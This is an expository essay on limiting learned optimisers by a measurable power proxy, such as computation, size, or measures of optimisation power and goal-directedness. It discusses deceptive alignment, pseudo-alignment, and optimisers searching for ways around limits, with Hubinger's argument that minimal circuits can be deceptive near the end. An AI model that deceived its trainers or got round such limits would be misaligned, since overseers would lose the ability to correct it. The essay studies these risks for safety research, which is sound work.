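# Bounding a learned optimiser's power by a measurable proxy

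## Learned optimisers and the proposal to limit their power

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training rather than step-by-step programming. The designer chooses a numerical measure of success, and a training process, usually gradient descent, gradually adjusts the system's parameters until its outputs score well on that measure. Training shapes what the system does on the training examples but doesn't specify how it does it. The trained system may work by search, generating candidate outputs or plans and selecting those that rank highest on an objective stored inside it. If that objective differs from the one the designer had in mind, a stronger search makes the difference matter more. One response is to let the system search freely as long as a measurable proxy for its power stays below a fixed limit.

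### What counts as a learned optimiser

This section takes its vocabulary from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of outputs, plans or policies for ones that do well on an objective the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible parameter settings, and so is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

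When training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, there are two optimisers. The training process is the base optimiser, and the criterion it uses to choose among models is the base objective. The network is the mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"), and the criterion its own search uses to choose among outputs is the mesa-objective. "Learned optimiser" is a plainer name for the mesa-optimiser, and it refers to the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. The mesa-objective is whatever inner objective happened to go with good scores during training, rather than one that somebody wrote down.

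The definition depends on what happens inside the network. Evan Hubinger defended that choice in an interview on the podcast AXRP. He argued that a network that searches and one that follows learned rules of thumb can behave identically throughout training and then differently on new inputs, so behaviour in training cannot show which one the designer has. Hubinger and colleagues concede, however, that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, and that with so little insight into neural networks it would be hard to tell whether a given model is one. The definition also leaves out problems that don't involve search. A small network can learn a bad habit without it, such as always heading for the nearest key, and a limit on search power does nothing to prevent this.

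### Why training might build a search

A network can do well at many tasks without learning to search. For example, it can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following simple rules. Chess and Go are harder to play this way. In 2019, the best programs for those games combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search, and Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network trained to play chess well without such a search would have to learn something similar.

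They sketch the trade-off in a toy model. Suppose an environment comes in $N$ varieties, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimiser has $P$ bits of optimisation power to spend, where each bit halves the space of candidate policies. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself costs $f(x)$. The remainder goes into tuning the network's behaviour in advance, and training has to spread that tuning over all $N$ varieties. The network's own search escapes this dilution, because it runs afresh on whichever variety turns up. On the assumption that training picks whatever puts the most optimisation power into each variety, it settles on the $x$ that maximises

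$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If $P = 10{,}000$ and, for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$, the best choice with 10 varieties is 5 bits of search and almost 1,000 bits of advance tuning for each variety. With 100 varieties, it is 50 bits of search and 75 of tuning. With 200, the whole budget goes into search. Nobody knows the true shape of $f$, and Hubinger and colleagues say that their model makes many questionable assumptions. The model supports only the qualitative conclusion that more varied environments favour learned search more strongly.

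Pressure towards compact models can also favour learned optimisers. A list of every turn in one long maze is longer than a general procedure for solving mazes, so a training process that favours short descriptions might produce a general maze-solver even if it used only that maze. Hubinger and colleagues add that larger models, and models that can store intermediate results, have more room to implement a search. In 2019 they expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and they gave theoretical reasons rather than examples.

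### The red doors, and two separate problems

Learned search would be much less of a concern if it always optimised for the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate how it can fail to do so with a hypothetical agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In the training mazes, an objective that gives 1 for reaching anything red produces exactly the same scores. If the agent is then placed in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, it may go to the blue door, or it may navigate just as skilfully to the red objects.

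Hubinger and colleagues call the agent robustly aligned if it keeps going to the blue door however the mazes vary. The agent that goes to the red objects is pseudo-aligned, because its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not across the data it may encounter later. A pseudo-aligned agent is more dangerous than one that gets lost in the new mazes, because it still pursues an objective competently, but not the intended one.

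Hubinger and colleagues distinguish unintended optimisation from inner alignment. In unintended optimisation, training produces a powerful search that the programmers didn't intend. That search may take extreme actions well outside the system's intended scope. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. It arises even where the designers are happy for the network to search, and even where pursuing the base objective would be safe. (Outer alignment is the separate problem of whether the base objective captures what the programmers want.) A system could have an inner alignment problem without unintended optimisation, or the reverse. If designers deliberately train a game-playing network to search, and its search pursues the wrong objective, it has only an inner alignment problem. If a text predictor plans ahead when nobody intended it to, but does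 so in exact pursuit of its base objective, it has only the problem of unintended optimisation.

Limiting a learned optimiser's power directly addresses the worry about extreme actions. It does not correct a wrong objective, and the hope is only that a weak search pursuing that objective will do less harm.

### Three responses

Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relation between the two objectives in a pair of equations, on the simplifying assumption that the learned optimiser finds the best policy by its own lights:

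$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right].$$

Training selects the parameters $\theta$ whose policy $\pi_\theta$ scores best on the base objective. The network with those parameters then selects the policy that scores best on the mesa-objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. The two objectives can differ because training evaluates the policy and does not act directly on $O_{\text{mesa}}$.

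Prevention removes the inner maximisation altogether. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping each system's tasks narrow, so that many specialised services together do the work of one general system. They also suggest supplying a hand-written search, so that learning one would improve the network's performance less. But they describe the conditions that produce learned optimisers as very poorly understood, so a designer could not be confident that prevention had worked. Keeping tasks narrow also loses some of the generality that makes advanced systems attractive.

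Alignment leaves the inner maximisation in place and tries to make $O_{\text{mesa}}$ agree with $O_{\text{base}}$. The main obstacle is that training data usually fit many objectives at once. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. A network that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight behave identically, so a base optimiser that selects on output has no basis for selecting one over the other. More varied training data help when objectives coincide by accident, but they do not rule out what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a learned optimiser models the training process well enough to behave as training requires until training can no longer correct it.

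The remaining option is to tolerate the network's search within a limit, even if nobody knows what it is searching for. This means weakening the inner maximisation so that the search cannot reach the most extreme policies.

### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to tolerate a learned optimiser within a limit seems to have no canonical paper. The earliest explicit statement appears to be Barnett's *Four Ways an Impact Measure Could Help Alignment* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. It follows *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, dated 7 August 2019, in a series by Barnett. An impact measure scores how much an agent changes the world, or changes what anyone in it can achieve, and is usually used to penalise drastic actions. One of the four uses Barnett considers is as a safety protocol while developers train and test a system whose inner objective they do not trust.

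Barnett was pessimistic about aligning arbitrary mesa-objectives, which he thought would need radical new insights. He proposed instead to "whitelist" the space of models, so that training could discover only certain safe optimisers. Each model would have an explicit optimiser at its core, and gradient descent would adjust a restricted set of parameters around it. The restriction should be tight enough that researchers can see what the inner search is optimising, but loose enough that searching over models is still worthwhile. He also proposed a different restriction, in which developers would use an impact penalty to limit how much power they give the learned optimisers during testing.

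The restriction on adjustable parameters keeps the inner objective readable, while the restriction on power limits the damage a bad objective can do in the meantime. The proposal derives from the restriction on power, which Barnett describes as a short-term patch. He admits that he finds it hard to picture exactly how the controls on the inner optimiser would work.

The passage about readable objectives soon reappeared in a comment under Holtman's *New paper: Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a LessWrong thread about a safety layer that keeps an agent from resisting changes to its goals. The commenter attributes the passage to "my post yesterday", which identifies him as Barnett. He was replying to a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, who had named three hurdles for any safety penalty: it must not miss anything, somebody has to decide how to trade it off against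 performance, and a model trained on it must learn to behave according to it at all times. The co-author considered the third hurdle the hardest.

Barnett agreed that this last hurdle is a huge problem for a penalty in the base objective. If the maze agent's training had included a penalty for knocking over furniture, its mesa-objective might have omitted that penalty, just as it omitted the difference between doors and red things. He therefore proposed constraining the inner optimiser itself, which is why he wanted it to be an explicit part of the model. In the post *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Hubinger also doubted that an impact measure could solve the inner alignment problems of a model whose mesa-objective is misaligned.

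Barnett did not intend to keep the penalty in the systems that developers deploy. This could be a problem because Hubinger and colleagues describe a form of pseudo-alignment that exists only because the search is weak. Suppose there are two strategies for achieving the mesa-objective, a simple one that also serves the base objective and a complicated one that does not. A learned optimiser that can find only the simple strategy will appear aligned. With more time to search, it may find the complicated one. If the penalty applies only during testing, it could cause good results in the same way, and they might not last once it is removed. The safer version of the proposal keeps the penalty for as long as the system runs.

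### The proposal stated, and what it needs

Neither Barnett nor Hubinger and colleagues write the proposal as a formula. In their notation it becomes a constrained version of the training problem:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(\theta) \le b.$$

The proxy $m$ is a measurable quantity that stands for the learned optimiser's power. It might be the number of computing steps behind each decision, the size of the model, or the distance between its behaviour and that of a trusted system. The bound $b$ is the highest value of $m$ that the designer permits. The learned optimiser's latitude is its freedom to search and act within that bound. The main attraction of this limit is that it does not include the mesa-objective, so a designer can apply it without knowing what the search is for.

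A bound differs from the penalties that Barnett and his correspondents mostly discussed. A penalty subtracts some multiple of $m$ from the score, so a model can exceed any given level of $m$ if the extra performance outweighs the penalty. For well-behaved problems, every bound has an equivalent multiplier on $m$, but the designer would need to know it in advance. It also matters how the bound is enforced. A timer that halts the network after a fixed number of steps works whatever the network has learned. A limit that exists only as a term in the training score works only if the network has learned to stay within it, so the co-author's hardest hurdle still applies.

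For the proposal to succeed, four conditions have to hold. The hurdles from Holtman's thread cover much of the same ground.

1. The designer can measure the proxy. Counting parameters or processor operations is easy. Measuring the search itself is not, given how hard it is to establish that a network searches in the first place. Practical proxies therefore tend to sit at some distance from the thing they stand for.

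2. The proxy limits real power. Every model under the bound has to be too weak to do serious harm, including designs that nobody has thought of, and a single efficient exception is enough to defeat the limit. For model size this link is unproven. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a later forum post, points out that there is no known way to show that a learned optimiser must be more complex than a hypothesis with no agent in it. The example of the single long maze suggests that search can even be the more compact option.

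3. The proxy still limits power after selection. A quantity may track power well among ordinary models and stop doing so once training looks specifically for models that score highly while keeping $m$ below $b$. That selection favours any design that gets more power past the proxy than its value of $m$ would suggest. A capable learned optimiser might also search for ways around the limit itself. Such a breakdown between a proxy and its target under selection is a Goodhart effect.

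4. Some value of $b$ is both safe and useful. There is a highest bound at which a misaligned learned optimiser still cannot do serious damage, and a lowest bound at which the system is worth having, and the lowest useful bound must not exceed the highest safe one. Nothing guarantees this. In the toy model with the illustrative figures above, let a cap hold the network's own search to 10 bits. With 10 varieties of environment the cap costs nothing, because training would choose only 5 bits anyway. With 100 varieties the total optimisation power behind each one falls from 125 bits to 109, and with 200 it falls from 100 to about 60. On those figures the limit costs most in varied environments, where a general system would be worth the most.

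## What optimisation power means and how it could be counted

Bounding a learned optimiser's power requires a number for it, and "power" can mean at least three things. One is effort, which is how many candidates a search examines or how long it runs. Another is selection, which is how far the search narrows the possible outcomes. A program that reliably reaches one of the best ten outcomes out of a million has selected strongly, however many candidates it examined. Power can also mean reach, which is the range of goals an agent could achieve from its current state, including goals it doesn't have. Unspent money, for example, adds to its owner's reach.

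A system can have a lot of effort, selection or reach without having much of the others. A badly written route planner can run all night and return a mediocre route. In the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a forum post that compares ways of counting selection, a reader imagines two buttons, one of which brings about the best possible world and the other a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the best possible world is a far more selective result. A brilliant planner locked in a cell has little reach. Harm depends mostly on selection and reach, but effort is what a designer can measure directly, as running time.

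### Counting selection in bits

The best-known count of selection comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It starts from a set $X$ of possible outcomes and an ordering of them by the optimiser's own preferences. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the total, and take minus the logarithm to base 2:

$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{x' \in X : x' \succeq x\}|}{|X|}.$$

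Suppose a program picks one of eight delivery routes and prefers faster ones. If it picks the second fastest, two of the eight routes, or a quarter, are at least as good, so the choice shows 2 bits of optimisation power. The fastest route would score 3 bits and the slowest 0. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one chosen.

The toy model in Hubinger and colleagues' *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* counts bits over policies rather than outcomes, and the two counts can differ. A network that has memorised good routes can score 2 bits on outcomes without searching, because the search happened during training.

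Yudkowsky interprets the figure as a measure of how improbable such a good outcome would be if no optimiser were at work. This suggests replacing the plain count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome when the optimiser doesn't act. Optimisation power is then minus the logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. If an action's results are uncertain, its optimisation power is the average of this quantity over the outcomes it might produce.

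The score changes with each of these ingredients, even if the program does the same thing. If the map also lists eight absurdly slow detours, the second-fastest route scores 3 bits instead of 2. If the map divides the fastest route into seven equally fast variants, eight of the 14 outcomes are at least as good as the one chosen, and the score drops to 0.8 bits. If the driver would have taken one of the two fastest routes half the time out of habit, the score is 1 bit. If the customer wants a long scenic drive, the ordering reverses, so seven of the eight routes are at least as good and the score is 0.2 bits.

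The default distribution is especially hard to specify. To build one for a friend driving to the airport, an observer has to imagine her turning at random at every junction, while keeping everything else known about the world the same. One commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default is the whole problem. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and a default distribution that reflects this already contains most of the information about difficulty that the measure was supposed to provide.

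The preference ordering is the more serious obstacle to limiting a learned optimiser, though. Computing this count requires knowing the mesa-objective, and the proposed limit was meant to work without that knowledge. Using the designer's objective instead would make a misaligned optimiser look weak. For example, a program that optimises strongly for the slowest route scores 0 bits when routes are ranked by speed.

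Yudkowsky suggests inferring the preferences from some of the evidence and checking whether they predict the rest. The improvement in prediction must be large enough to justify the added assumption that there is an optimiser. Without this test, any outcome can look highly optimised. Thirty coin flips always produce some sequence, and a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would have exerted 30 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky also says that nobody will be able to calculate exact optimisation power for the vast majority of real problems. He offers the measure as a standard for thinking about algorithms, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed instrument.

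### Chance, time and utilities

An ordering ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another, which becomes a problem when results are uncertain. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) gives the example of two agents facing eight possible outcomes. One gets the best and the third-best with equal probability, while the other gets the second-best nine times in ten and the fourth-best otherwise. The ordering alone isn't enough to rank these agents. If all eight outcomes are equally likely by default, the first agent averages 2.2 bits and the second 1.9, but this comparison works only because the logarithm implicitly gives each outcome a numerical value. The post concludes that comparing optimisers this way amounts to comparing how much reward they collect, which casts doubt on the usefulness of starting from an ordering.

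Time raises a similar difficulty. A system could be judged by the state it reaches at the end, or by the best or worst state along the way. One that spends a year gathering resources may look weak until it uses them. Bits also add up over time. If the days are independent, and a ten-day run counts as equally good only when it does as well on every day, then 2 bits a day comes to 20 bits. A cap in bits would therefore have to specify the period it covers and when to measure.

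*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include utilities, which measure how much better one outcome is than another. Reaching the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it barely beats the worst. One possible measure is the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. However, utilities have no natural zero or unit. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives them from consistent choices between gambles, and adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them all by a positive number gives utilities that represent the same choices.

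Take four equally likely outcomes with utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0. The best two account for 5/6 of the total, so reaching the second-best scores 0.26 bits. Adding 10 to every utility alters no preference, but the share becomes 25/46 and the score 0.88 bits. Measuring each utility from that of the worst outcome, $u_{\min}$, removes the problem:

$$\text{OP}_u(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{x' \succeq x} p(x')\,(u(x') - u_{\min})}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,(u(x') - u_{\min})}.$$

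Here $p$ is the default distribution. But the score now depends on the worst outcome listed. Adding a catastrophe with zero probability changes the score, even though nothing that could actually happen has changed.

The post also examines a construction by John Wentworth, which turns utilities into probabilities by setting $q(x) = 2^{u(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes them sum to one. If action $a$ produces outcomes with probabilities $p_a$, the average number of bits needed to describe those outcomes in a code designed for $q$ is

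$$-\sum_x p_a(x) \log_2 q(x) = \log_2 Z - \mathbb{E}_a[u].$$

The action with the highest expected utility is therefore the one with the shortest average description. This equivalence is exact, but it adds nothing as a measure, because the bits that one action saves over another are just the difference in expected utility, and doubling the utilities doubles the bits saved. A sequel formally set out the requirements for a better measure and showed that no measure could meet them all at once.

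### Real optimisers don't sample at random

In a 2019 forum discussion, alignment researchers objected that real optimisers rarely work by random search, which is what comparing an outcome with a random draw suggests. In random search, 20 bits of optimisation means trying about a million candidates and keeping the best. Gradient descent instead evaluates one point, finds the slope there and moves, without ever ranking the whole space. A search may also examine one region in fine detail and miss a much better region that a coarser search would have found. The coarser search is then more powerful, but neither its resolution nor the number of points it tries shows this.

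One participant thought the definition still made sense as a measure of what an optimiser achieves, and that only the assumption of random search behind it should be dropped. That seems right, but the assumption was useful for setting a bound. If optimisers sampled at random, $k$ bits would take around $2^k$ trials, so capping trials would also cap selection. Better methods can achieve the same selection in far fewer steps. For example, finding one entry in a sorted list of a million takes about 20 comparisons. Another participant noted that a long search may only indicate a difficult domain or an inefficient method, rather than strong selection.

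A proposal in the same discussion was to count how much training narrows the probability distribution over a network's weights. An advantage of this measure is that it refers to the network rather than the world. The reply was that a narrowing of weights isn't comparable with a narrowing of outcomes, and that its relation to optimisation depends on both the algorithm and the problem. For example, gradient descent can fail badly, or converge unreasonably fast because it happened to start in the right place.

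### Capability multiplied by alignment

A definition from 2020 does without an outcome space. It compares progress on the two objectives directly. Let $L(t)$ be the value of the base objective after $t$ steps and $G(t)$ the value of the mesa-objective, both written so that higher is better. An optimiser's capability is its average improvement on the starting value over an unlimited run:

$$C_{\text{base}} = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(L(t) - L(0)\right), \qquad C_{\text{mesa}} = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(G(t) - G(0)\right).$$

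The alignment factor $\alpha$ is the first quantity divided by the second, provided that both are finite, so that

$$C_{\text{base}} = \alpha \, C_{\text{mesa}}.$$

If the learned optimiser improves its own objective by 8 on average and the base objective rises by 4, then $\alpha$ is one half. Suppose a designer caps $C_{\text{mesa}}$ at $c$. If $\alpha$ is positive, the base objective can improve by at most $\alpha c$, so a tighter cap allows less useful work. If $\alpha$ is negative, progress on the mesa-objective lowers the base objective, and the cap limits that loss to at most $|\alpha| c$.

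This reasoning assumes that $\alpha$ stays the same when the cap changes. The equation is true by definition, so it gives no reason to expect this. The assumption fails for a learned optimiser that looks aligned only because it cannot find a more complicated strategy. Its $\alpha$ would be high under a tight cap and lower once the cap was relaxed.

The definition itself also has problems. Its author gave an example in which the human designer is the base optimiser and gradient descent is the mesa-optimiser, which "truly" minimises the size of the gradients. But when gradient descent starts near the top of a hill in the loss, it moves onto steeper ground, so the gradients grow before they shrink. A commenter replied that stable resting points would be a better description, and the author later accepted that the stated form of the mesa-objective was wrong.

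The author also conceded that the factors aren't unique, since anyone can rescale an objective without changing what it favours. Doubling $G$ doubles $C_{\text{mesa}}$ and halves $\alpha$. A cap of 8 is therefore meaningless until someone fixes the units of an objective that nobody wrote down. Even then, a designer would have to know $G$ and track it indefinitely. An average over an unlimited run also leaves out any damage that the system eventually repairs.

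### Reach as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a formal definition of reach. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and the effect of an action depends only on the current state. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number and stands for a possible goal. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most discounted reward that any policy can expect from state $s$. Power is an average of this over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

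$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down, and can never leave that state, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to a second state has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. If it can visit the second state only on alternate steps, its POWER is about 0.59 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

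POWER requires a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over possible objectives, whereas the bit count requires the agent's own objective. The result is sensitive to the choice of distribution. If $\mathcal{D}$ puts all its weight on the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues address this by rearranging which states receive which rewards. They prove that, under certain symmetries, a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most of these rearrangements. This shows that one position tends to offer more power than another, but it doesn't provide the figure for a single position that a bound needs.

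POWER also describes the position more than the agent in it. $V^*_R$ is the value of playing perfectly, so a novice and a chess champion facing the same board have the same POWER (an appendix relaxes the assumption of optimal play). To calculate it, a designer would need to know how every action changes the world and then find the best policy for each goal in the distribution. The theorems cover finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and most real tasks don't meet those conditions. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a step that the agent can certainly reverse in one move changes POWER by at most 0.01, so a monitor might detect no large jump until the agent did something it couldn't undo.

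### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduced maximum-entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it is pursuing a particular goal. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing goals to a system is justified when it is useful for prediction.

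Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each with equal probability. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The proposed goal gives a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each level of success that a mouse could have, the method finds the most random policy that achieves it. In this example those policies choose a direction $d$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[U \mid d])$, where $\beta$ runs from 0 for a mouse that moves at random to infinity for one that never misses. (Negative values cover a mouse that avoids the cheese.) The score of the actual policy $\pi$ comes from whichever of them, $\pi'$, predicts it best:

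$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and $|D|$ is the number of options in each. For this mouse the best fit is $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives its moves an average log probability of −0.50. A coin toss gives them −0.69, so the score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

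For the perfect mouse, this measure gives the same score as Yudkowsky's count, since getting the cheese is the better of two equally likely outcomes. The 80% mouse averages 0.8 bits on his count but scores 0.28 bits on this measure. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0 on his count and a full bit here, because systematic avoidance is just as predictable as pursuit. This removes one of the difficulties with a misaligned optimiser. Rescaling the utility function also leaves the score unchanged, because doubling $U$ halves the best-fitting $\beta$.

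When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. They tested both the known-goal and unknown-goal scores in CliffWorld, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. Both scores fell as they made the agent's actions more random. In another test, they kept the policies optimal and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The known-goal score fell because more policies now did well by accident. The unknown-goal score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal than the one it had.

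That version looks closer to what a bound on a learned optimiser needs, but its results depend on which variables the observer includes. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so an observer learns little from scoring a language model on the text it produces. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system steers, the score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one early difference sends them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge all this, and add that the observer must be able to run chosen policies in the environment and that the calculation may be intractable for large problems.

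When the class of goals is a neural network, the search may miss the best-fitting goal, so the algorithm gives only a lower bound on the true score. This also makes it hard to enforce a limit, because a designer needs assurance that the score is below $b$, and a lower bound can't provide it. A high score doesn't mean that a system is dangerous, either. For example, the perfect mouse gets the maximum score in its two-way choice, but it can only reach some cheese.

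Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Even the mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and the measurement can change depending on which description is used. They also add a second mouse that watches the first. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, and the computation required by available methods for solving such cases grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

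*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the worry that goals are a matter of interpretation by defining its measure relative to a stated list of candidate objectives, which makes the interpretation explicit. This is reasonable for describing how a system behaves, but less helpful for setting a safety limit, which has to hold for objectives missing from the list and in a world where people and programs react to what the system does.

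## Limits on computation: time, size and serial depth

Computation is the easiest proxy to measure, because counting parameters, operations or seconds doesn't require finding a search inside the network. The architecture can also enforce a limit by itself. A standard language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, in which the input goes once through a fixed stack of layers. Training changes what the layers compute but can't add more layers.

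A program can score low on one of these measures and high on another. A program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order is very short but extremely slow. A table that stores the right answer for every possible input is quick to consult but enormous. A limit on time rules out the shuffling program and a limit on length rules out the table, so the choice of limit affects what kind of network training produces.

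### Penalties on time and on length

Hubinger and colleagues view learned optimisation as delegation, in which training leaves some of the optimising for the network to do when it runs. A penalty on running time discourages this delegation and favours working out good heuristics during training and storing them in the network. Linda Linsefors also proposed a time penalty in 2019, the year their paper appeared.

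Their toy model of environments with $N$ varieties can show the effect. Suppose, as an addition to the model, that each bit of search at run time costs $\lambda$ bits' worth of score. Training then maximises

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + (1 - \lambda)\,x.$$

With the earlier illustrative figures, $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, the best choice is $x = N(1-\lambda)/2$, if the budget allows it. For 100 varieties, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ cuts the search from 50 bits to 25 and raises the advance tuning from 75 bits to about 94. The total drops only from 125 bits to 119, because precomputed heuristics replace most of the lost search.

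A penalty on description length, the number of bits needed to write a program, has the opposite effect and favours search, as in the example of the single long maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that evolution was under this kind of pressure, because a compact genome had to specify a whole brain. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it has no such bottleneck.

Counting parameters is closer to measuring description length than to measuring time, so a cap on model size could favour search, which it was supposed to restrain. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to get as much performance as it can from a model's capacity, which favours compressed policies such as search. But a very small network may have no room for search. It may also be unable to represent the base objective accurately, so any objective it pursued would be at best an approximation. Nobody knows which of these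 effects dominates at a given size, so size is hard to use as a bound on its own.

### Cheap objectives and the cost of deception

A time penalty should also put deceptive optimisers at a disadvantage. A deceptively aligned optimiser has to do its task, learn what the base objective is and keep looking for a safe moment to stop cooperating. An optimiser that has the right objective can skip the extra work. With a fixed amount of computation, the deceptive one has less left for the task and should score worse. Hubinger and colleagues don't know how large this overhead is. On a complex task it might be tiny compared with the computation the task itself needs, and gradient descent might get stuck on a deceptive solution even if there is an honest one that needs less computation.

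The drawback of a time penalty is that it can favour the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. Training can likewise give a network an objective that usually goes along with the base objective but takes less computation to pursue. A time penalty strengthens the incentive to do so, even where the network would perform better with the right objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the penalty a "double-edged sword" because it makes learned optimisers less likely to arise, but makes those that do arise more likely to have the wrong objective.

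Penalising description length looks worse in every respect. It favours search, and it favours simple objectives, most of which are wrong. It may also favour deception, because a deceptive optimiser can learn the details of the base objective from its environment instead of storing them.

Time penalties keep a learned optimiser's search weak, but they also make a bad objective more likely. This doesn't rule out the proposal to tolerate a learned optimiser within a limit, because that proposal already accepts that the objective may be wrong. However, the limit then has to prevent harm by itself.

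### Are minimal circuits safe?

A Boolean circuit is a set of simple logic gates wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output. A penalty on size or depth, pushed to its limit, would select the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem. Hubinger and colleagues proposed, in what they called a speculative conjecture, that neither of these circuits can be a learned optimiser. The intuition is that a search evaluates candidates it then rejects, whereas an ideal circuit would compute the answer directly.

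Hubinger tested a related idea in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). His mentor on the project, Paul Christiano, had argued that the shortest program for a hard task could be deceptive, and had left open whether the fastest one could be. There was some reason for hope, because a deceptive program must spend time checking whether training is over. Hubinger argued that this hope fails when the task involves learning. His argument has four steps:

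1. Take a set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$ so varied that the smallest circuit with a good average score first searches for a policy that suits the task at hand and then runs it. An example would be sorting images into categories that the task itself defines through a set of labelled examples.

2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the search returns a deceptive policy. This could happen if quick searches tend to find simple policies and the simple policies are deceptive.

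3. Merge the tasks into one large task, which begins by picking one of the originals at random. Their states stay separate, and no action leads from one to another.

4. The expected score of a policy $\pi$ on the merged task is its average score on the originals, where $V_T(\pi)$ is its score on task $T$:

$$V_{\text{merged}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}} V_T(\pi).$$

Requiring a given score on the merged task is therefore the same as requiring that average score on the set, so the same circuit is minimal for both. That circuit runs a deceptive policy whenever the bad task comes up, so there is a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive. The fastest method of searching for a policy may settle on one that isn't itself the fastest. The penalty applies to the circuit as a whole, but the circuit need not apply a similar penalty to the policies it searches over.

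This result is conditional. One commenter observed that the proof uses no property of deception, so the same argument would work for any other property, and that it never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. On this reading, the proof shows that two open problems are equivalent, and the result depends on whether a suitable set of tasks exists.

Another commenter doubted that it does, asking why the circuit would learn a policy instead of having the best one built in if speed is all that matters. The commenter argued that we use machine learning because we don't know how to write the direct program, which would be faster. Hubinger replied that built-in answers take too much computation when there are enough tasks. For example, he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent at finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. The commenter agreed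 that a giant table of answers would do worse in such cases, but still expected good heuristics to beat learning.

Hubinger's argument undermines the inference that a circuit must be safe because it uses as little computation as possible. Even if he is right, a hard cap could work if it were too low for the circuit to find and run a dangerous policy. He concluded that time penalties might still be part of a solution to inner alignment, but not the whole of it.

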